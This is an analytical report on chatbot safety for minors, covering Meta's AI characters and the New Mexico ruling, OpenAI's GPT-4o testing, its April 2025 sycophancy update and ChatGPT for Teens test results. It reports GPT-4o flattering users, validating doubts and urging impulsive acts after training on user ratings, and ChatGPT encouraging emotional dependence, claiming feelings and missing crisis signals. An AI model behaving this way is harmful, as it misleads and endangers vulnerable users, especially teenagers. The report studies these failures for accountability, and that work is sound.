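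A law that required testing and record-keeping would largely remove the choice of whether to test. An operator without test results would already have broken the law, so its lawyers could no longer protect it by advising against a study. Staff would also not need to persuade a manager that a test was worth running. Large-scale testing is feasible. According to The Decoder, Meta itself sent thousands of crisis prompts, written from a minor's perspective, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI without telling the companies that run them.

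A company required to test its product could still avoid finding problems by choosing easy prompts, stopping after the first good result or letting its lawyers write the only surviving report. The law would therefore have to set minimum requirements for the prompts, the grading and the records. It could also require the company to give the results to a regulator, much as product-safety law requires companies to report hazards. Outside researchers could then check some of the results, though terms of service may hinder them. Character.AI, for example, said that Meta's tests had broken its terms.

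Lawmakers could also limit how plaintiffs use test results. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove that the maker was at fault, partly because allowing it would discourage repairs. A similar rule could protect a test if the company acted on what it found. The rule should not protect a company that launched a product with a serious known fault, because that would deprive an injured child's family of some of their best evidence. This limited protection would cover the June 2025 study if Meta's account of it is true, but not a warning that managers overruled.

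Biedscheid's order is a small step towards independent research. Meta must keep its existing research tools available, and university oversight boards, rather than Meta, will decide which researchers and methods qualify. Research will therefore depend less on Meta's willingness to investigate. But the tools mainly cover public posts, so they are unlikely to reveal much about private conversations with chatbots.

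### The pause on teenagers' access

On 23 January 2026, three days before the internal papers became public and ten days before the trial began, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks. Reuters' *Meta halts teens' access to AI characters globally* (2026) reported that the suspension would last until a new version with parental controls was ready. The suspension covered teenagers' accounts and, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters*, people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age prediction identified as probable teenagers. Both groups could still use the general Meta AI assistant.

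A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company paused teenagers' access because it was developing new characters for both adults and teenagers and did not want to build parental controls twice. The timing suggests that the coming trial may have mattered too, although Meta had already announced parental controls in October. Under that earlier plan, teenagers would have kept their access while the company built the controls, but now they had to wait. Meta could have made them wait in early 2024, when staff asked for an off switch and no teenager had yet grown attached to a character.

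Meta has since added controls to its general assistant. In July, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* that parents would receive alerts when their children talked to the assistant about suicide or self-harm. On 5 October, the company extended parental supervision to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Parents who turn it on can see the topics their child has raised over the past seven days, but not the conversations, and can choose a setting stricter than the default for users aged 13 and over.

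This is a sensible compromise between a teenager's privacy and a parent's need to know. A list of topics may look harmless during a crisis, but an alert about suicide gives the parent a reason to act immediately. But the alert depends on software recognising the danger, and the chatbots tested in the SAFE-Teen benchmark missed about half of the indirect signs of suicide risk. Meta does not appear to have restored the characters for teenagers, so the new version has yet to be tested in regular use with them.

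### The outcome in New Mexico

The jury trial ended on 24 March 2026 with a verdict that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms. The jurors found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on about 208,700 monthly users under 18 and two kinds of violation.

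Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury. On 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million in addition to the penalties, mostly for the treatment of young people. He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram for five years. Most of his findings concern social media. He did not decide who had refused parental controls for the AI characters or whether Meta should have launched them, so the verdict does not settle the dispute over the 2024 papers.

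The judge ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using a chatbot to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor. The order about adults covers what Sinha and Davis had recommended in January 2024, and Meta says Zuckerberg agreed with them at the time. The order about minors goes further than his reported decision because it covers romance as well as explicit conversation and applies to all users under 18.

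Meta said it would appeal, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). The five-year period will pause during an appeal if the company posts a bond. Later in August Meta settled with other states, according to ABC News' *Meta settlement sparks social media changes for teens* (2026). In October New Mexico won a much larger judgment in a separate case about Facebook users' data, which ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026) explains.

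The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) calls the result "five years of court-supervised reform". But Biedscheid refused the state's request for an independent child-safety monitor because he found its proposed standards vague and often aspirational. Meta will instead report on its own compliance every six months, and the state can return to court if it believes the company has fallen short.

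That will be difficult to judge for the chatbots. The judge said he wanted to set objective requirements, but he did not specify how Meta should test whether it had prevented romantic conversations with minors. No chatbot is likely to refuse every attempt to start one. If Meta's next test finds a failure rate of 1%, the company could present it as a great improvement on 66.8%, while the state could argue that each failure violates the order. Meta also does not have to publish the rate, so the state may have to run its own tests to learn it.

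## GPT-4o: a shortened test period and an update withdrawn within days

Meta's launch decisions became public mainly because a state sued the company, but OpenAI has published its own account of a release it regretted, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it made the model too sycophantic. The model's first release, in May 2024, is still in dispute. Staff told reporters that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests into a week, and the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide cite that week in a lawsuit. OpenAI tested the model before both releases, but it either didn't test for the harm at issue or tested for it in conversations much shorter than real ones.

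### One week of testing in May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. That July, three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet the launch date set by the company's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the Post, testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

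A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though the launch had been stressful. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week had been enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". He said he had agreed with company leaders in April that, if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held practice runs and booked human evaluators in several cities. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

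The fallback plan was a good idea, because staff can reject a model more easily when doing so doesn't cancel the launch. But it only helps if somebody recognises an alarming result, and advisers in a hurry are more likely to miss one.

The protocol was also limited to catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, that could kill many people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It did not address teenagers' safety, so GPT-4o could have passed a month of these tests and still responded badly to a suicidal 16-year-old.

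### How the Raine family's complaint uses the launch

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to beat a Google event by one day and personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. It also alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned evaluation into one week.

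The Post's report supports the claims that testing was limited to a single week and that staff complained. It doesn't mention months of planned tests or Altman overruling anyone. The complaint also quotes William Saunders, a former engineer, describing safety work as "rushed and not very solid", but he resigned in February 2024, three months before the launch.

The complaint makes a stronger argument about the kind of test OpenAI used. In August 2025 the company published safety scores for GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers sent one prompt and graded one reply, but 73.5% in tests with several exchanges. The longer tests may also have used harder prompts, so length may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a launch reviewer who saw only the 100% score would have been badly misled about how the model treated someone who kept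 talking. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

The family also blames changes to OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. Five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. When users raised mental health, the model was supposed to let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations, though the rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling it.

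Raine and Raine call the loss of the refusal rule the root of the problem, but KIDBench also counts a bare refusal as a fault. The instruction never to quit carries a different risk, because it keeps the model talking after a person should have taken over. OpenAI could have compared the two approaches in long simulated conversations before it changed the rule, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

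### The flagged messages and OpenAI's defence

OpenAI runs moderation software that scores messages for signs of self-harm and other problems. Raine and Raine allege that the software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages per week allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped any of his conversations, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

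If these figures are right, OpenAI had evidence that one child was at risk, but it was spread over hundreds of separate scores. An image related to his plans, which he uploaded on his last night, allegedly scored zero. A system that judged each message alone would have missed that image, but a weekly count would have shown that flagged messages had risen roughly tenfold. The complaint describes flags generated by software and leaves open whether any employee saw them.

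OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer of 25 November 2025, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI also blamed misuse of the product, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The company said the family had quoted only selected excerpts, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal (The Decoder).

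The long history of suicidal thoughts is directly relevant to causation, and the quoted passages may look different in the context of the sealed transcripts. The 100 referrals help OpenAI less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one reply and undermine that advice in the next. The misuse defence is even weaker as an account of good release governance, because an operator that admits 13-year-olds should expect some of them to raise self-harm, whatever its terms prohibit.

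No court has decided who is right. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December, with Judge Ethan Schulman presiding. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. Judge Conway rejected the same argument for design claims against Character.AI, but the California court does not have to follow her ruling.

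### The April 2025 update

OpenAI released its sycophantic update two weeks after Adam died, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that, with the update, GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies. The family's complaint quotes this admission as if it described the model Adam used. A better source for the family is OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

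OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. According to the post-mortem, the company added a reward signal for this update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

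A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If ratings carry 10% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever ratings carry more than a third of the weight. Two changes that each push the model some way towards flattery could therefore pass separate tests, yet make the flattering answer win when engineers combine them.

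The combined model then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour | OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Did not stop the launch | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not name sycophancy |
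| A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version | Those users seemed to like it | They measured ratings, preferences and usage |

Reviewers had to weigh good numbers against the testers' unease. They chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had convinced them that something was wrong with the model, which was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

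OpenAI could notice the problem and withdraw the update quickly because the fault was obvious to many people at once. A fault that affected only teenagers in distress would have produced far fewer complaints, and possibly none by Sunday.

### Why satisfied users were the wrong test

The A/B test was flawed because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it, and a larger sample would not have fixed this. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings produces a more flattering model, which then scores well on the same measure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophancy as a model exploiting quirks in its human evaluators to look better without improving its answers.

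Users are also badly placed to notice harm when they rate a response. Someone who asks whether to confront a friend may give a thumbs-up when the chatbot agrees, then regret the confrontation a week later, when the rating is already in the data. A teenager who likes a chatbot that always takes her side against her parents would count as a satisfied user, and her growing dependence on it would improve its usage figures.

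Averages also hide rare cases. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In an A/B test with 100,000 people, that would be about 150. Even if all of them disliked the new version, the share of satisfied users would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, and a slight improvement for everyone else would hide the drop.

OpenAI's launch review did not include a direct test of sycophancy. Testers could, for example, ask each question twice, once neutrally and once as a user already committed to a bad plan, and count how often the model changes its advice to agree. To test for risks to minors, they could write prompts about stopping treatment or hiding a problem from parents. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of the review.

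### The promised changes and later practice

In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to make sycophancy evaluations part of its deployment process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block launches over problems such as deception or personality, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing ...". It planned to have volunteers try models in an "alpha" phase before launch in some cases, to announce even minor updates, and to explain their known limitations.

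Some evidence suggests that OpenAI followed through on measurement. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy and avoiding emotional reliance, according to Fortune (2025). Tech Digest reported that by October OpenAI was adding measures of emotional reliance and of mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI has also disclosed unfavorable results, such as GPT-5.6's decline in long simulated conversations about self-harm.

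The same release is a reason to doubt OpenAI's promise about blocking launches, because the company went ahead despite this proxy measurement after live experiments showed no such decline. In April 2025 it had also gone ahead when good results from users conflicted with another warning. The 2026 experiments provided much better evidence than the 2025 results because they measured bad replies instead of satisfaction. But a company that had promised to act on proxy measurements could have waited until it understood why the proxy and live results differed.

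OpenAI does not appear to have named any release that it blocked over a model's personality or sycophancy. Such a case would be the clearest sign that the new rule works. The post-mortem also does not identify who approved the April launch or mention the Safety and Security Committee, the board body that oversees safety.

### An internal estimate of users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". With more than 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 1.2 million people, as the Australian Psychological Society noted. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups may overlap.

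The estimate is a count of users whose conversations showed these signs. Because the signs are so rare, small detection errors can change the result greatly. If the true figure were 1.2 million, a method that found 90% of those people but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users would report about 1.9 million. Counting only explicit signs also lowers the estimate, because it leaves out people who only hint at their intentions. The estimate is good evidence that the number is very large, but it doesn't show whether the number is closer to one million or two million.

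The figure also does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Among hundreds of millions of users, many will be in distress whatever the chatbot does.

The estimate doesn't separate users by age, which is its biggest limitation for judging a launch to minors. If minors were 5% of weekly users and showed these signs at the same rate as adults, about 60,000 of them would show them each week. Both assumptions could be far off, and OpenAI could improve on them with its own age data.

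OpenAI reported improvements when it released the estimate. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. On prompts about suicide, the share of replies that followed the company's rules rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The failure rate in ordinary conversations may be lower than the remaining 9%, but with so many people raising the subject, even a rate of 1% would affect about 12,000 people a week.

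One of the newer lawsuits in California alleges a failure after these improvements. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's suit alleges that he told ChatGPT in late March about suicidal thoughts and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, as The San Francisco Focal reported. The court has not tested the claim.

Publishing the estimate was still useful because it showed regulators and parents the scale of a problem that only OpenAI could measure. The company accepted the risk that lawyers would quote the figure against it. Regular estimates that used the same method and counted minors separately would also show whether a new model had made the problem worse.

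### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits on 14 October, and Texas sued later that month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight suits filed on 14 October share lawyers and contain long identical passages. They are therefore closer to one investigation than to eight independent ones.

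The states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They allege that the company rushed out successive models with too little safety testing, despite whistleblowers' warnings about the dangers. They say the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings helped give a false impression of safety. The states also describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent, and accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

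A state suing over deception avoids one of the Raine family's hardest problems, connecting a death to what the chatbot said. The state can instead compare what the company told parents with what the company knew, much as New Mexico did in its case against Meta. Inadequate testing matters here because a company that has not checked how its model handles long conversations about self-harm has little basis for assuring parents that it handles them well.

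OpenAI's publications contain some evidence the states can use. In its post-mortem, OpenAI acknowledges that it had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, and the August 2025 scores show how much worse GPT-4o did when a conversation continued. The states still have to identify specific statements to parents that this evidence shows were misleading. A general remark that safety is a priority would be harder to disprove than a claim that the app suits 13-year-olds.

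*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. They also want limits on the development of models that can improve themselves, a demand that has little to do with whether ChatGPT was safe for a teenager. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. Those protections now include a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens. They are relevant to what a court should order now, but they do not answer the claim about what OpenAI told parents before it introduced them.

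## ChatGPT for Teens: a version built for minors and what outside testers found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, almost a year after Adam Raine's parents sued the company. Users get its protections only if OpenAI knows or predicts that they are under 18. In an outside test, accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version even after the testers wrote that they were 13. Parental alerts also failed to arrive during explicit conversations about suicide, although OpenAI's reply to this finding is partly convincing.

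### The product and the evidence published with it

ChatGPT for Teens is a mode of the ordinary app. It adds instructions, filters and features to an account if the owner gives an age from 13 to 17 or if age prediction estimates that the owner is under 18. Its content filter, which teenagers cannot turn off, restricts graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, content promoting extreme dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should also avoid romantic language, do nothing to make users emotionally dependent on it, and never suggest that it is conscious or feels anything.

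For schoolwork, a Study Mode gives hints and questions instead of finished answers, and teenagers see a reminder to use it when they seem to be taking a shortcut. Parents or teenagers can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in that mode. Parents who link their account to their child's can also block the app during Quiet Hours and receive alerts about possible suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. But teenagers choose whether to link their accounts and can unlink them at any time.

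OpenAI said it based the protections on developmental science, expert input and testing, but it gave no test results for the new features in its launch post. It instead cited the under-18 scores in its system cards, which measure how a model replies to difficult prompts, not whether alerts or age prediction work. In January the company had named the American Psychological Association and two other organisations among the experts it was consulting, but had not said what they advised.

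On launch day, Torney and Radesky, who work for or advise Common Sense Media, published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They welcomed a distinct version for minors but wanted to know how well OpenAI detected teenagers who logged out or gave a false age, how many families had linked accounts, how long alerts took and how often they failed.

The worldwide rollout began immediately, and OpenAI expected to finish it within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The rollout was gradual, but OpenAI did not say what results would lead it to pause. The eating-disorder alerts did not start until 10 September, so for more than three weeks, parents who had read the announcement could have been relying on alerts that were not yet available.

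### Two kinds of error in age prediction

OpenAI began using age prediction on ChatGPT in January 2026. The software considers how long an account has existed, when and how its owner uses it, and the owner's stated age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that ChatGPT defaults to the safer version when the company is unsure of a user's age. An adult mistaken for a minor can regain full access through Persona, an identity-checking company, which may ask for a live selfie or an identity document. In some places, including Italy, the law requires users to verify their age, as OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains.

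That January post gave no error rate. The best-known figure comes from a March Wall Street Journal report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the system at one point classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. The number of minors in the adult version is probably lower than the 12 million you get by multiplying these figures, because teenagers who state their real age go straight into the teenage version.

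Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors. Half of the minors state their real age, so the software has to find the other 50,000 among 900,000 adults. OpenAI has not published the share of adults its software wrongly flags as minors, so the figures for adults below are invented, as is the second row.

| Setting of the software | Minors missed | Minors treated as adults | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults treated as minors |
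|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only fairly clear cases | 12% | 6,000 | 3% | 27,000 |
| Flags doubtful cases too | 6% | 3,000 | 8% | 72,000 |

The second setting protects 3,000 more minors but restricts 45,000 more adults, or 15 for each additional minor protected. Many people would accept that for a mode that mostly filters content, since an adult can undo the mistake with a selfie. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults complained that proving their age invaded their privacy. A missed minor loses every protection, and nobody tells the parents.

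Adults would also make up 22% of the teenage version's users under the first setting. If OpenAI used that version's records to estimate how many minors are in distress, it would have to correct for those adults.

### The adult mode as a test of the error rate

The same 12% error matters much more if the adult version includes erotica, because the 6,000 missed minors in the worked example could then have sexual conversations with ChatGPT on request. Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" in October 2025, and Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) linked the January introduction of age prediction to preparations for adult content.

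OpenAI briefed its advisory council on wellbeing and AI about the plan that month. Engadget, citing the Journal, reports that all eight members objected. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that one member, citing users who had died by suicide, feared the company would create a "sexy suicide coach".

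The company continued with the plan for another two months. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that it delayed the mode in early March to concentrate on other priorities, then put the plan on hold indefinitely on 26 March. According to Android Authority, the company wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment first. On 6 September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date.

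The advisers gave their warnings before the planned launch, which did not happen. It is hard to know how much credit they deserve, because The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) also describes pressure from staff and investors.

A better age gate could address only one of the advisers' objections. OpenAI could require an identity check for an adult mode, instead of admitting everyone the software failed to flag as a minor. A missed prediction alone would then not let a minor in, but an adult who passed the check could still become dependent on the chatbot.

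### Alerts that did not arrive

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had spent five weeks testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts when OpenAI announced the new version. It repeated the tests from 25 August to 28 September and published the results on 7 October. Its *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period. Most came from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17, some of which the testers had linked to a parent's account.

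To find out what triggers an alert, testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent. They posed as four teenagers aged 13 to 17, each in a crisis involving suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. No parent received an alert within OpenAI's target of one hour. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester posing as a 13-year-old who talked for 15 minutes about harming herself without triggering an alert.

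Accounts that the institute had used for weeks produced only four alerts. Before the launch, the institute sent 990 prompts from a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of them called for crisis resources. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, the institute sent 450 prompts from a second account, which produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the subject. Neither alert included the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether it had happened that morning or the night before.

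ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the findings inaccurate because most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI had told the institute that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent links an account. The institute found that some of its accounts had passed that point and others had not, but it did not publish how many were in each group.

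The strength of this result depends on the number of eligible accounts. If all 13 were eligible, getting no alerts would put the 95% upper bound on the chance of an alert at 21%. If only five were eligible, the bound would be 45%, and the result would be compatible with a system that catches nearly half of such conversations. Such a system would still perform poorly on explicit disclosures, but better than one that almost never works on new accounts.

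The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a disclosure is. This is possible, but the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks, so the linking delay could explain some of the difference. Testers could separate the two explanations by linking new accounts, using them only for homework for a week, and then disclosing a crisis.

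OpenAI's reply also reveals a fault in the launch. A parent who links an account in the evening because a child seems desperate gets no alerts until late that night, and OpenAI's help page mentioned this delay only after the institute's test. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any other fix in response to the report.

### Replies to teenagers in crisis

The institute also compared replies before and after the launch. Three psychiatrists judged that 201 of its 390 mental-health prompts needed a crisis resource, and testers sent them from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

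| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

If the prompts were independent, a change as large as the one for hotlines would occur by chance in only about one in 40 comparisons. The rise for trusted adults is about as unlikely to be chance, but the three-point fall in the share of replies with any resource could easily be. The changes also differed greatly by subject. After the launch, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use.

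The teenage mode may not have caused these changes. OpenAI published system cards for new models in August and September, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot separate the effects of a model change from those of the new settings. OpenAI could have separated them during its gradual rollout by comparing teenage accounts with and without the mode on the same day.

The content of the replies was often good. ChatGPT refused to help a supposed 13-year-old hide an eating disorder from her mother, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told her to see a doctor. But while nearly every reply to a crisis prompt before the launch contained a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger, only 13% did afterwards. The replies also became shorter but harder to read, rising from about an eighth-grade level to nearly a tenth-grade one on the same prompts.

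In one conversation, a tester described going four days without sleep and hearing voices, and ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred. OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update had shown the danger of training on users' ratings, and a teenager in that condition is especially poorly placed to judge which reply is better.

The institute sets a pass mark of 95% for connecting users to help. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and psychosis and mania, both before and after the launch. This standard may be somewhat too strict, because testers scored every reply, and a chatbot that has just given a hotline number need not repeat it in each message. The institute also found that ChatGPT offered unneeded crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention disorders, and it warned that teenagers might stop reading such referrals.

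### The other safeguards

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch. It was less consistent when the relationship was implied. When asked whether it was cheating on the user, it answered as a partner would. In another exchange, it refused to act out a scene involving a gun and then began it in the next sentence.

ChatGPT's friendly manner barely changed after the launch. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", the same words it had used before. It also named a favourite colour and said it was glad the user enjoyed their chats. None of these replies is dangerous on its own, but they conflict with the limits OpenAI had announced on ChatGPT claiming to have feelings.

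Several controls were easy to bypass. A teenager could leave Study Mode during Study Hours by deleting a short tag from the message, and could avoid Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. In 80 tests with Study Mode off, the homework reminder appeared 91% of the time, but ChatGPT completed the assignment every time, up from about 80% before the launch. Testers saw only two reminders to take a break in nearly 2,000 prompts.

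Age prediction did worst. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing about puberty, middle-school homework and locker combinations. They eventually said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version. If the system had a 12% chance of missing each account, it would miss three out of three less than once in 500 tries. The test accounts may have been harder to classify than average, because they were new and adults were writing the messages, but a stated age of 13 is about as clear a signal as OpenAI could get.

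The replies also raise a legal problem, because some of an operator's duties under SB 243 depend on whether it "knows" that a user is a minor. OpenAI could argue that its records listed the user as 19, while a parent could point to a reply that began "At 13".

### The rating and the organisation behind it

The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing the teenage version and keep minors out until independent tests show its protections work. It based the rating mainly on ChatGPT's missed chances to get users help. ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or sexual roleplay in these tests, although 4,000 prompts cannot rule out rare failures.

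A ban on minors would work badly with the present age checks. As with Character.AI's ban, teenagers would have a reason to give a false birth date, and the institute's test suggests that they would then stay in the adult version, without even the filter. The institute therefore wants OpenAI to treat all users as minors until they prove they are adults. That would solve this problem, but in the worked example up to 900,000 adults would have to prove their age to protect 50,000 minors who had not stated theirs.

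Common Sense Media tests products and campaigns for laws about them. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, called it an advocacy group, while ABC News called it a watchdog. It also receives money from OpenAI, and in January 2026 the two agreed to back a joint ballot measure on children's AI safety in California. Because it campaigns for stricter rules, it has a reason to find faults, but OpenAI's funding also gives it a reason to overlook them.

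The institute has some protections against both. It bars current employees and affiliates of its funders from its advisory board, according to Teach Magazine. It also let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors but gave the company no say over the conclusions. But the institute did not measure how often its graders agreed with one another. Publishing the full prompts and replies would let others check the scores, though OpenAI could also train its models on them.

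OpenAI also campaigns on youth safety policy. It has published a Teen Safety Blueprint on how AI should treat young users, and its June public policy agenda lists youth safety as one of two safety priorities, alongside the safety of its most advanced models (OpenAI, 2026). A company that wants to shape the rules for minors has a particular reason to publish its own error rates, because lawmakers cannot otherwise judge whether the methods it recommends work.

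### What a separate version implies about the adult one

In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, published on launch day, Elgan (2026) argued that the teenage version was an admission that OpenAI knows some features are harmful and can switch them off, but leaves them on for adults because they are profitable.

Many of the restrictions for teens do not imply that the adult version is defective. An adult may reasonably want help with a violent novel, even if the teen version refuses that help to a 13-year-old. The case for a defect is stronger with emotional dependence, because if it is wrong for a chatbot to encourage dependence in a 17-year-old, doing so does not become harmless when the user turns 18.

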